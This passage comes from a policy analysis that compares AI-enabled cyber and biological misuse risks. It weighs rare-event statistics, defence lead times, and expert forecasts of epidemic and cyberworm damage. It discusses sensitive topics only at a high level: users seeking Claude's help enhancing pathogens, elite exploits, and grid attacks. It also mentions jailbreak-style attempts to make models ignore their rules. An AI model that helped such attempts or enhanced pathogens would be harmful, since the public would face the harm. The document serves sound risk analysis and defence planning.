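Suppose a catastrophic AI-assisted biological attack has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, independent of other years. The chance of going five years without one is then 0.99^5, or about 95 percent. A world with this risk would therefore almost always look as calm as ours has since 2021.

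| Assumed probability of an attack each year | Chance of no attack in five years |
|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 99.5 percent |
| 1 percent | 95.1 percent |
| 10 percent | 59.0 percent |
| 50 percent | 3.1 percent |

The lack of attacks since 2021 is evidence against the view that an attack was as likely as not in any given year. It is almost no help in distinguishing an annual risk of 1 percent from one of 0.1 percent. An official who initially thought these two equally plausible should, after five years without an attack, lower the probability of the higher figure only from 50 percent to about 49 percent. It would take roughly 300 years without an attack to reject an annual risk of 1 percent by the usual statistical standard, which rejects a hypothesis if it gives the observed record less than a 5 percent chance.

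Yet a risk of 1 percent a year would be enormous, 1,200 times the level at which biological misuse ranked above cyber misuse in the earlier hypothetical example.

Even five years is too long a test period, because the risk has changed over that time. The models of 2021 could do much less than those of 2026, and someone could warn about where the technology was heading without predicting an attack the following year. If AI began to give attackers useful help only in the past two years, only those two years test the warning. At a risk of 1 percent a year, two years would pass without an attack 98 percent of the time.

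A lack of attacks also doesn't prove a lack of interest. War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* recounts that Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking its model Claude for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. Hiding one's country is weak evidence of a plot, since a legitimate scientist might do it to get around regional restrictions. But the cases suggest that developers and intelligence agencies may see earlier stages of an attack than the public, which sees completed ones.

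Anyone who doubts the biological risk because there have been no incidents has to apply the same test to cyber. No AI-assisted cyberattack is known to have killed thousands of people, let alone a million, so by Kratsios's reasoning, warnings of a cyber catastrophe would also be overblown. Daily intrusions show that attackers are active and that defences fail. There is no comparable evidence for biology, but the intrusions don't establish how likely a cyber catastrophe is. Analysts can be certain about moderate cyber harm, but for the worst scenarios they are relying on an estimate about a rare event, just as their opponents are.

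In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, published by CNAS in November 2025, Egan, Michaels and Withers take a position between the two sides. They list more autonomous cyber weapons, wider access to the knowledge needed for biological weapons, and damaging malfunctions as threats, without ranking them. They write that the United States should not adopt policies "built solely on speculative fears", which supports those who prefer to act on visible harm. However, they call a wait-and-see approach "woefully inadequate" for many AI risks, because effective safeguards take time to develop. They also argue against waiting because a disaster could turn the public against AI, much as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set back nuclear energy for decades.

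They want the government to notice and respond to threats faster by funding its AI testing centre properly, preparing plans for particular scenarios, and rehearsing its incident response with AI companies. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, similarly wants clear triggers for action before a crisis, and thinks voluntary safeguards are not enough. With such triggers, officials could watch for something other than an attack. For instance, they could agree in advance that a certain result in a laboratory trial will lead to stricter controls, and the absence of that result would then be evidence for waiting.

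### Limited money and visible results

Supporters of putting cyber first can accept all of this arithmetic and still make a practical argument. Governments have few people who understand frontier models, and staff who spend a month on one danger can't spend it on the other. Officials should therefore prefer the problem where they can see whether their work succeeds. Within months of starting a programme to speed up software repairs, they can measure how many known flaws remain open, how long intruders go unnoticed and how quickly a hospital gets its records back. If the numbers don't improve, managers can try something else.

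Biosecurity offers no such check on whether it prevents catastrophic attacks. Suppose a programme halves the yearly probability of such an attack from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The chance of five years without one rises only from 95.1 to 97.5 percent, so there would most likely be no attack in that time whether the programme worked or not. A government could spend money on ineffective biosecurity for a generation without finding out.

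This point matters for managing a programme, but it doesn't measure how much good the programme does. If the attack would kill 60 million people, the halving would still prevent 300,000 expected deaths a year, even though nobody could observe it. Officials can also check parts of a biological defence when they can't check the whole. Guerra describes a RAND strategy with four lines of defence: limiting access to dangerous information, keeping materials from attackers, detecting misuse early, and responding fast enough to deter an attack. Investigators can test whether a DNA supplier catches a suspicious order, or time how long a health authority takes to notice a simulated outbreak. Such tests don't prove that the risk has dropped, but counts of patched software don't prove that about cyber catastrophe either.

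The practical argument also depends on what an extra dollar achieves, which varies widely in cyber. Large technology companies have the money and the self-interest to protect themselves, as CSIS acknowledges. Extra public spending on them would probably prevent little harm. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists roundtable nevertheless found that firms invest too little in security, because each firm pays the full cost while much of the benefit goes to others. Volunteers who maintain open-source software have even less reason or ability to pay, though thousands of companies may rely on their code.

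Public money is likely to do the most good in these neglected places, which include small businesses and local water and electricity suppliers. Fixing their weaknesses would be worthwhile even if AI helped attackers less than CSIS expects, because ordinary criminals already exploit them.

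## The case for ordering by lead time, or for no ranking

An official who thinks cyberattack is the more pressing danger may still have good reason to start work on biology first. Lead time is how far ahead of a threat work on a defence must begin. Some defences take years to build, so an official who waits until the threat is visible will be years late. Analysts who rank by lead time put first the threat whose defence must be started soonest, even if another threat is worse. The Federation of American Scientists, by contrast, doubts that officials can judge AI risk one domain at a time.

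### A few weeks' notice

Leicht and Phillips-Robins, fellows at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, base the lead-time argument on the response to Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic gave selected companies access before any wider release. Engineers at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and at the security company Palo Alto Networks used the model to find and patch flaws before attackers could exploit them. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think a head start of a few weeks may have been enough, because these companies control their own code and can change it quickly.

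Leicht and Phillips-Robins expect a similar jump in biology. AI companies want their models to do biological research, and the two authors think the ability to help design biological and chemical weapons will probably come with that skill, much as hacking ability came with skill at writing software. A few weeks' warning would be far less useful in that case. Nobody can develop a vaccine in that time, and it is hardly enough to stockpile protective equipment or set up a network to detect new pathogens. They suggest, without setting dates, that governments start on these defences ahead of time, along with synthesis screening, in which DNA suppliers check their customers and orders.

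They also worry about how an unprepared government will react to a dangerous model. Its only quick response is to keep the model off the market, as the US government briefly did with Anthropic's models in June 2026. If officials rely only on approving releases, each release may have to wait while the country's defences catch up. Even a ban fails with an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, because nobody can recall it. Someone who dislikes regulation therefore has a reason to want biological defences early, since they make a panicked crackdown less likely.

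### What an early start achieves

To illustrate the argument with numbers, suppose one defence is a patching campaign that takes one month and the other is a programme of vaccines and surveillance that takes four years. In each field, AI has a 10 percent chance each year of giving attackers a decisive new capability. An official can start work now or wait until that capability appears. The table shows how long people would face the new threat without the defence.

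| Defence | If work starts when the threat appears | If work starts now |
|---|---|---|
| Patching (one month) | 1 month | Almost no time |
| Vaccines and surveillance (four years) | 4 years | About 9 months on average |

Starting early reduces exposure by more than three years with the slow defence and by at most a month with the quick one. These numbers are invented, but even if the yearly chance were 50 percent, starting the slow defence now would reduce exposure by more than a year.

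The comparison changes if one of the threats has already arrived, as cyber has according to the 2026 warnings. Each month's delay in patching then adds a month of exposure, starting now. If the official can fund only one programme, the choice is between leaving people without patches now and leaving them without vaccines later. That choice depends on how likely and how severe the harm would be in each case, which nobody has been able to estimate reliably for biology. Lead time is a good reason not to postpone biological defence merely because the threat is further off, but it doesn't show that biology should come ahead of cyber.

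An early start can also produce the wrong defence. CSIS warns that fixed lists of dangerous DNA sequences will not be enough once people can easily design new organisms, and that efforts to extend them could quickly fall behind. Stockpiled equipment may expire before anyone needs it. Both problems are reasons to prefer defences that don't depend on predicting the particular pathogen.

### What to build before a biological warning

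SecureBio's essay *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* is about getting warning of the moment when a model crosses into dangerous biological capability. SecureBio regards the early sharing of Mythos as a success that depended on one company's choice, and wants a permanent system in place before the biological equivalent arrives, whenever that is. Under its proposal, the federal government would require independent biological tests of any model it buys or deploys. It would also protect developers from some legal liability if they submit their models for testing and address the risks that testers find. Technical bodies would standardize the tests so that officials could compare results between models and over time. A national standard would keep advanced biological capabilities away from users with unverified identities.

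This system would serve officials who have to decide whether a model is safe to release. SecureBio tests models itself and might gain work from such rules, but its point about relying on one company's goodwill is sound. The greater difficulty is that a test only gives a warning, and if the warning first comes shortly before a model's release, health agencies have only weeks to do work that takes years. The tests would have to detect the trend several model generations earlier, which is one use of SecureBio's own index of biological capabilities. SecureBio also acknowledges that someone would still have to decide who may declare that a model has crossed the threshold, and what should happen then.

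A RAND (2026) report led by Steph Guerra proposes a broader programme of nine measures. RAND's podcast *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) gives the scope as events at least ten times the scale of COVID-19. Guerra puts confirmed COVID-19 deaths at about 7 million, which implies a minimum of around 70 million deaths. Using CNAS's estimate of nearly 29 million COVID-19 deaths would make that minimum about four times as high.

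The measures fall under the four lines of defence that Guerra described in her interview. Three cover access to dangerous information and AI tools, and one covers access to materials. Three more should deter attackers through early warning, rapid response to outbreaks and better ways to trace an attack to its source. The last two are for detecting misuse, and one of them has companies, agencies and governments share warning signs. *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, Homeland Security News Wire's summary of the findings, explains that sharing is needed because a customer's request may not look clearly wrong to one supplier, but several suppliers who pool their records may see a pattern.

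RAND matches these measures to different attackers. Cutting off information and materials might stop a lone individual, but a state could get around such controls, so RAND would try to deter it by raising the cost of an attack or the odds of getting caught. Some safeguards will take years to build and test, and several lose their effect if the United States acts alone. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, Guerra says that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed", which is when an early start is most useful. Starting early also has a drawback, because restricting biological data that scientists now share freely could slow their research. Guerra proposes tiered access, with the most sensitive data open only to legitimate scientists.

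Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), in *Deterrence by Resilience*, put more weight on what happens after a pathogen has begun to spread. They want potential attackers to expect that the United States would notice an attack early, limit the damage and recover. The Harvard team proposes a nationwide system to monitor wastewater for pathogens, with a trust fund that releases emergency money automatically. Major hospitals would keep clinical trials ready to start at short notice, and government programmes would develop prototype vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause epidemics or threaten national security.

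Most of this is work for Congress and federal agencies, though the team also addresses companies, foundations and other countries. They call for urgent action but set no completion dates for their principal recommendations. They do want the law to specify how quickly the monitoring system, once running, must detect a threat.

Deterrence only works on attackers who care whether they succeed and what happens afterwards. States usually do, but CNAS thought they were unlikely to launch a large biological attack in the near term anyway. An apocalyptic group may not be deterred by the prospect of a good public health response. The monitoring and vaccines would still save lives if such a group attacked, so the case for them doesn't depend on deterrence.

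### Patching software and stopping an outbreak

The difference between weeks and years comes from how people repair the damage in each field. When someone finds a software flaw, a programmer writes a fix, colleagues test it, and customers install it. The fix is only information, so the software company can copy it to millions of machines at almost no cost. In an outbreak, doctors first have to notice that an illness is unusual, and a laboratory has to identify the cause. Health workers then find infected people, isolate and treat them, and vaccinate others one at a time with doses that factories have to produce. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues describe the development of the COVID-19 vaccines as the fastest in history, but about eleven months still passed between the publication of the virus's genetic sequence and the first approval of a fully tested vaccine in the West.

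| Stage | Software flaw | Outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the problem | Possible before any attack | Usually after people fall ill |
| Making a remedy | Often days or weeks | Months or years for a new vaccine |
| Delivering it | Fast where software updates itself, slow on old equipment | Slow, because each person needs a dose |
| Limiting damage meanwhile | Disconnect machines and restore backups | Isolate and treat patients |

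Sherwood-Randall and colleagues call biology "offense-dominant", meaning that attackers have the advantage. Pathogens copy themselves, while defence is expensive, spread among many organisations and slow to start. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, a blog post about a RAND paper, lists only one advantage for defenders, which is that they have more money, better facilities and open access to science, while attackers have to work in secret. That advantage could shrink as biotechnology gets cheaper. The post also calls the parallels with cybersecurity "stark", and in both fields an attacker may need only one gap while defenders have to cover them all.

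Browser makers are among the fastest organisations at patching. A hospital may have a scanner that runs on an old operating system and can't be updated until the manufacturer has checked that the new software is safe for patients. A power plant may keep the same control equipment for decades and be able to stop it only during planned maintenance. In May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware disrupted British hospitals two months after Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw it exploited. Releasing a patch can increase the danger for owners who are slow to install it, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw.

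The Federation of American Scientists notes that many critical systems remain "insufficiently hardened" even as attack tools have spread. AI can speed up finding flaws and writing fixes, but it can't easily provide the money a small hospital needs to replace its equipment. Leicht and Phillips-Robins are right about companies that control their own software, but defending the weakest targets against cyberattacks may take years too.

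Some biological defences could be put in place fairly quickly. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* claims there is a credible path to securing the supply of synthetic DNA soon enough to matter, although it counts fewer than 50 people worldwide working on the problem full-time. The obstacle is the number of suppliers that have to take part. In *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify. Many suppliers operate in poorer countries that don't require screening, often because governments haven't yet considered the question rather than because anyone opposes it. An individual company could start screening orders long before a worldwide system is complete, but until then a dangerous customer may find a supplier that doesn't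 screen.

Other defences don't depend on knowing the pathogen. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommend metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample and so can reveal a pathogen that nobody was looking for. Better ventilation and air filters remove airborne germs of any kind. In an outbreak where new cases double with each round of infection, cleaner air that prevented a quarter of infections would cut the tenth round from about a thousand new cases to 58. If it prevented half, the outbreak would stop growing. Clean air would do little against a disease that spreads by touch or through food. Refitting a country's buildings would take years, but the work can begin before anyone knows what AI will help attackers make.

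A War on the Rocks article by a researcher who uses AI in bioengineering supports this kind of preparation for a different reason. It argues that AI tools can already help moderately skilled people alter existing viruses but cannot invent new ones from scratch. The main near-term defence against AI-enabled biological attack is therefore the ability to stop pandemics of known viruses. Such defences also save lives in natural pandemics, which a government can consider when deciding what to build, even though that benefit has no place in a ranking of AI misuse.

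### Why a single ranking can mislead

The Federation of American Scientists objects to ranking by domain because cyber and biological risks interact. Ransomware that locks a hospital's records does more harm during an epidemic, when the wards are full and health authorities need data on new cases. Biological defences also rely on computers. DNA suppliers use software to check orders, and disease monitoring requires laboratories to send in their results. A government that paid for a new monitoring network but neglected its computer security could lose the network just when an outbreak began.

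*Converging Risks* generalizes from this kind of connection and argues that AI risk arises from the interaction between increasingly capable tools and the institutions and infrastructure through which they operate. An attack on the power supply can disrupt communications, the economy and military readiness, and false information released at the same time can confuse responders. But governments built separate agencies and treaties for nuclear, biological and other dangers, assuming that specialists could manage each one separately.

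The report uses the "Swiss cheese" model from accident research, in which each layer of protection has holes and a serious failure happens when the holes line up. Someone who ranks cyber first and funds only cyber protections may miss a hole in the biological ones that makes the whole system fail.

This is a good reason to look for connections, but it doesn't make the two dangers equal. Most of the connections involve computers, so they strengthen the case for cyber defence more than for biological defence. A highly contagious engineered virus could kill millions even if every computer kept working. The Federation of American Scientists itself makes a partial ranking when it calls cyber "perhaps the most immediate and scalable pathway to worst-case outcomes". Its objection applies better to a single overall ranking than to comparisons on one measure, such as how soon each danger might arrive.

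### Dividing a budget without a ranking

A budget-holder who declines to rank cyber and biology still has to decide how much to spend on each. Splitting the money equally treats them as equally deserving, and keeping last year's shares repeats whatever ranking produced them.

One practical response is to first fund measures that help with both cyber and biological risks. The Federation of American Scientists wants the US government's AI testing centre to have more capacity for independent evaluations, and agencies to have more permanent technical staff. It also proposes a National AI Reserve Corps of outside experts the government could call on in an emergency. Officials would arrange contracts and security clearances beforehand, because normal federal hiring is too slow for a crisis. Building expertise has a lead time too, and the same people could help whether the next dangerous model is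 better at hacking or at biology.

For other proposals, the federation recommends that officials ask who or what each one treats as the relevant actor, what evidence and historical comparisons it relies on, and which risk or opportunity it addresses. It also suggests they ask what evidence would change their minds, and whether that evidence is likely to arrive in time for them to change course. The answer to the last question depends on lead time. A company can write a patch after it has evidence of a flaw, but a health agency needs to start building a monitoring network before it has evidence of an engineered outbreak.

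The federation also advises working on whichever part of a risk is most tractable, whether that is the threat, the vulnerability or the consequence. On its own, this advice could lead officials to fix many small problems because they are easy. Officials also need to ask how much harm each project would prevent, and whether someone else would pay for it anyway, as large technology companies probably would for their own security. A rural hospital, by contrast, may be unable to replace its old computers without a subsidy, and the new machines would help it through both a ransomware attack and an epidemic. Comparing projects this way is still ranking, but a cyber project can come first in one case and a biological project in another.

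Officials can also divide a slow project into stages. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose a reserve of biotechnology companies modelled on the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, under which US airlines commit aircraft for use in military emergencies. The companies would agree in advance to provide services such as drug design, computing power and manufacturing. The government could settle the contracts early and leave much of the production until a threat appeared. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), a report on RAND's crisis exercises, recommends preparing playbooks so that officials don't have to invent a response during the crisis. Such preparations are usually much cheaper than full stockpiles, and they shorten the lead time for the remaining work.

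A budget-holder comparing stages across projects needs to know how long each takes, what it costs and who is responsible. RAND and its biosecurity partner Helena brought 15 experts together in Washington in May 2026 to turn proposed biological safeguards into plans of this kind. RAND's *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* describes how the group identified measures of success, necessary resources and likely obstacles for each safeguard. Hospitals and utilities need similar plans for replacing their old systems. Until both sets of plans exist, an official can be confident that a vaccine takes longer than a patch, but not that a monitoring network takes longer than securing a country's hospitals.

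## How much harm each could do, and how likely it is

Since 2025, several research groups have tried to quantify both risks. Cyberattacks cost billions of dollars every year but have killed few people. Researchers have more data on cyberattacks than on biological attacks, but they mostly measure financial losses and seldom estimate deaths. Biological attacks have been rare, so estimates of their risk depend mainly on specialists' judgement. Forecasters think AI could raise the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills at least 100,000 people.

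### The harm so far

The 2017 computer worms WannaCry and NotPetya were plausibly the most expensive cyberattacks ever. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) of GovAI, an AI governance non-profit, estimate that WannaCry cost about $1 billion and NotPetya about $10 billion. WannaCry contained an accidental kill switch that stopped it after seven hours, and NotPetya's makers had tried to confine the damage to Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti think that with modest changes to the code, either worm could plausibly have caused about $100 billion in damage.

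Everyday cybercrime costs more than either worm did. Victims reported nearly $21 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025, about double the 2022 figure. Global estimates run to hundreds of billions of dollars a year, but they depend heavily on what researchers count. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* surveys 27 estimates and counts stolen money, the cost of responding to attacks and spending on defence. It leaves out stolen intellectual property, lost reputation and harm to national security. A total that includes defence spending can rise because companies spend more on protection, even if attackers do no more damage.

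Deaths from cyberattacks are harder to trace. Health researchers at the University of Minnesota estimated that ransomware attacks on US hospitals killed 42 to 67 Medicare patients between 2016 and 2021. In 2025, a London hospital trust confirmed that a cyberattack on its blood-testing supplier had contributed to a patient's death. Nobody has linked a single cyberattack to as many deaths as even a small epidemic causes.

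Small groups have also killed few people with biological weapons. A religious sect in Oregon made 751 people ill in 1984 to try to swing a local election, but nobody died. Contaminated letters sent through the US mail in 2001 killed five people and made 17 others ill. The Japanese army killed far more people when it attacked Chinese towns with disease before and during the Second World War. Historians dispute the death toll, but the highest estimates run to hundreds of thousands. The worst biological attacks on record were therefore much deadlier than any known cyberattack, but an army at war carried them out, not the lone attackers who most worry AI researchers.

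### Forecasts of a man-made epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to make better predictions, has run the largest study of expert opinion on AI and biological weapons. Its paper, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, reports the views of 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Both groups estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3 percent.

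The institute then described 13 abilities that AI might gain and asked how each would change the risk. One was matching a top team of virologists on a written test about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The median expert thought the yearly risk would rise to 1.5 percent if AI could do that. Several other abilities raised the estimate by a similar amount. People who worry about biological weapons may be more likely to work in biosecurity, which could bias the experts' answers upwards, but the superforecasters gave similar answers.

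Most participants expected that AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. The experts gave their 1.5 percent estimate of the risk when they thought that result was years away, so they may not hold it now. After learning of the early result, some might decide that AI was more dangerous than they had thought, while others might decide that the test was a poor guide to danger and keep their estimate near 0.3 percent.

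In a different scenario, where AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make a live virus, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25 percent. That estimate fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies kept their most capable models proprietary and protected them against tricks that make a model ignore its rules, and if major economies required DNA suppliers to screen their customers and orders. Together, these safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the increase from AI. But the condition on AI companies may already be impossible to meet, since RAND found that some models anyone can download are nearly as capable as the frontier ones.

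Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, gets a similar result by breaking the risk into parts. He considers only individuals and very small groups who make a virus in order to start an epidemic. His model has six inputs:

- the number of people with a given level of scientific training
- the share of them who could make a virus in a laboratory
- the share whom the authorities would catch or stop
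- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does

Righetti supposes that AI enables an extra 10 percent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus and helps attackers plan. The number of people who could do this then rises from about 89,000 to 981,000. He also assumes that people without a doctorate in laboratory biology become twice as likely to try. He expects about one attack in five to grow into an epidemic, and his central estimate is that an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people.

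| | Without this AI help | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, Righetti | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| Expected deaths a year, Righetti | 2,000 | 14,000 |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, reviewers | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Expected deaths a year, reviewers | 2,000 | 8,000 |

The reviewers were six subject experts and five superforecasters. Righetti himself estimates that AI adds 12,000 expected deaths a year, which he equates to about $100 billion. If AI also helped attackers find new viruses, the total could reach 50,000 a year. These estimates assume no further safeguards.

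Righetti's 90 percent range for expected deaths with AI help is 1,200 to 305,000 a year. The weakest input is probably his estimate of how many people would try. He puts it at about 0.3 in a million per year among people with doctorates in laboratory biology, a rate too low for any survey to measure. Because he multiplies the inputs, a tenfold error in this one would cause a roughly tenfold error in the expected deaths.

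Righetti's results are weaker confirmation of the Forecasting Research Institute's than their apparent closeness suggests, because the institute helped him run his survey and the two studies are therefore not fully independent. The two studies also measure different things, since the institute asked about any epidemic caused by people, which could include a laboratory accident, while Righetti left out accidents, state programmes and weapons that don't spread from person to person.

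### Forecasts of cyber losses

The closest cyber counterpart is Halstead and Righetti's study of worms that destroy or lock up data. They argue that the main obstacle for attackers is finding what they call an elite exploit, which can take over widely used software and spread without anyone clicking on anything. WannaCry and NotPetya both used exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed, and both attacks came within two months of those exploits leaking in April 2017. Halstead and Righetti take this speed as evidence that attackers had mainly lacked a powerful enough exploit. They also think many people would release worms if they had the means, because individual hackers regularly did so between 1998 and 2005.

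In each round, 17 to 21 cybersecurity experts and superforecasters considered a scenario in which AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit within three months. In this scenario, anyone could download the AI models, and the models had no safeguards. In the study's risk model, this adds roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm. The respondents' median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Their estimates of the yearly damage from all such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

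Righetti's figure for biology is $100 billion, compared with $1 billion to $10 billion for worms, which suggests that AI would add 10 to 100 times as much risk from biology as from worms. This comparison is rough. The biological figure is based on deaths, valued at about $8 million each, and apparently leaves out the economic damage of an epidemic, while the cyber figure leaves out deaths. The figures also cover only worms and lone biological attackers, so they omit other kinds of cyberattack and other sources of biological risk.

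The two AI capabilities may also arrive at different times. The median expert expected AI to give hackers this much help in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029, but both groups answered before Anthropic announced Mythos. Halstead and Righetti now call those dates conservative. They don't think AI gives hackers this much help yet, because Anthropic has not publicly released a version of Mythos without strong cyber safeguards. But they can't rule out that an openly available model of similar ability would.

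*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of attacks, with models of nine scenarios. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and the damage from each success. In seven of the nine, the AI systems available at the time increased the expected yearly damage. No single factor explained the increase, so AI seemed to help attackers attack both more often and more effectively.

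The evidence behind Murray and colleagues' estimates is thin. Nine human experts estimated AI's effect in only one scenario. For the others, the researchers used language models to simulate experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible answers. The models' estimates of how much AI would increase the number and size of attacks were often lower than the human experts' estimates. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures.

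Even slight help from AI could add billions of dollars in damage because cybercrime already costs so much. In *Global Cybercrime Damages*, Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) start with $1 billion and $10 billion in extra damage and work out how much AI help would cause each. If cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, to take a round number, a 2 percent increase would add $10 billion. AI could cause that increase through thousands of small frauds, without any single catastrophe.

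Forecasters expect much of the increase to come from fraud. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert expected victims to report $46 billion in losses to the FBI for 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. The $24 billion difference is only the effect of faster progress, since criminals would also use AI in the slow scenario. Many respondents thought deception would be a main cause, including faked voices, faked videos and messages written for a particular victim.

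### Could a cyberattack kill thousands?

The best-known way a cyberattack might kill many people is by causing a long blackout. The Council on Foreign Relations argued, in a report that predates today's AI models, that US defences would probably not stop a capable and determined attacker. Some utilities might block an intruder, but many might lack the tools to notice one. In a scenario from the insurance market Lloyd's, attackers had to disable only 10 percent of the generators they targeted to cause a widespread blackout. *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026) quotes a senior Energy Department official who said that expanding the grid to power AI gives adversaries more places to attack.

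A catastrophic blackout would have to be far larger than any that hackers have yet caused. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that an attack would have to cut off power to about 100 million people for roughly a week to cause $100 billion in damage. That is about 10,000 times the disruption of any recorded cyberattack on a power grid. In December 2015, for example, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for up to six hours.

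GovAI examined two ways to cause such a blackout. Attackers could physically damage important equipment, or they could start a failure that spreads across the grid and then keep power from being restored. Neither had one key technical obstacle that AI could remove. The main constraint seems to be the attackers' capacity to run such a large operation, whereas a worm attack could depend largely on one powerful exploit.

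The two positions are compatible, since CFR asked whether a skilled attacker could cause a blackout and GovAI asked what it would take to make a blackout catastrophic. The most capable attackers are states, which have to fear retaliation. AI would change the risk most if it gave the same capabilities to people with less to lose, or if war removed a state's reasons to hold back.

Even GovAI's huge blackout might kill fewer people than an epidemic. At normal US death rates, about 17,000 people in a population of 100 million die each week. If a week without power raised the death rate by 30 percent, which is only an assumption, about 5,000 more people would die. The death rate would have to rise to nearly seven times normal that week to cause 100,000 extra deaths. A blackout lasting months could do much more harm, because water, food and medical supplies all depend on electricity.

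### Two surveys that mix deaths and money

The two most quoted recent surveys of AI risks cannot show whether cyber or biological misuse is worse. In both, an event qualifies if it kills enough people or costs enough money, and the two thresholds are far from equivalent.

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public how likely AI was to cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62 percent, the median superforecaster 70 percent and the public 35 percent. Experts and superforecasters thought such an event, if it happened, had an even chance of coming by 2035.

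Forecasters most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduced into critical infrastructure. Military AI systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. It is hard to conclude from this that cyber is the greater risk, because the threshold for deaths is so low. If a life is worth $10 million, 50 deaths are equivalent to $500 million, which is 1/200 of the financial threshold. The ranking reflects what forecasters expect to cause a serious event, not what could kill the most people. It also includes accidents, which are not misuse.

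The panel also considered a much higher threshold, the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. The median expert gave a 2 percent chance of AI causing such a catastrophe by 2100 if AI progresses slowly, and a 10 percent chance if it progresses rapidly. A cyberattack could hardly kill that many people by itself. But the forecasts don't measure the risk from biological misuse alone, because they cover every way AI might cause such a catastrophe, including loss of control.

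The MIT survey of 272 experts defined a catastrophe as more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. If a life is valued at $10 million, a million deaths are equivalent to $10 trillion, or 100 times the financial threshold. A cyberattack could therefore count as catastrophic while doing far less harm than a biological attack that just met the threshold for deaths. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* introduced the survey by describing harm "that could kill millions", but gave the full definition further down.

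The survey in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then change their answers. For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm. They gave the category of weapons and cyberattacks a 21 percent chance of catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 if no new precautions are taken.

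Like the 12 percent they gave for a world with cost-effective precautions, this figure covers cyberattacks and biological weapons together. It could reflect a high chance of a very expensive cyberattack and almost no chance of a biological catastrophe, or a substantial chance of each. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that broad categories may hide important differences, but used them to keep the survey manageable, since the experts already had 24 risks to consider. The researchers also warn that their thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent.

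### How the unit changes the order

An example shows how much the ranking depends on the assumed probability and on whether harm is measured in deaths or dollars. Suppose a major cyberattack has a 20 percent chance of happening each year and would kill 10 people and cost $20 billion. These cyber figures are invented. Suppose also that an epidemic would kill 100,000 people and has a yearly chance of either 0.3 or 1.5 percent, the two medians from the Forecasting Research Institute's biology study. The example values each life at $10 million and ignores the epidemic's economic damage.

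| Event | Yearly chance | Expected deaths a year | Expected loss a year, including deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 20% | 2 | About $4 billion |
| Epidemic, lower chance | 0.3% | 300 | $3 billion |
| Epidemic, higher chance | 1.5% | 1,500 | $15 billion |

Biological misuse ranks first on deaths at either probability. On total loss, cyber misuse ranks first at the lower probability and biological misuse at the higher one. The total-loss ranking changes when the epidemic's yearly chance passes about 0.4 percent, a difference too small for any forecaster to claim to detect.

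The comparison also depends on the value assigned to a life. If the epidemic's chance stays at 0.3 percent, the expected loss from biology exceeds that from cyber once a life is valued at more than about $13.4 million, which is close to the values US federal agencies have used in recent years. The assumed death toll matters even more. The example uses 100,000 deaths, the minimum in the institute's question. With Righetti's central estimate of 2.5 million, even a 0.3 percent chance gives 7,500 expected deaths a year and a loss of $75 billion.

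These totals include harm that would happen without AI. If new AI capabilities raise the epidemic's yearly chance from 0.3 to 1.5 percent, they add 1,200 expected deaths and $12 billion a year. Doing the same subtraction for cyber requires estimating how likely the attack would be without AI. If AI raised the chance from 15 to 20 percent, it would add half an expected death and about $1 billion a year. If the chance would be 20 percent even without AI, AI would add nothing, though the attack would still be a serious problem.

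### Deciding without a single probability

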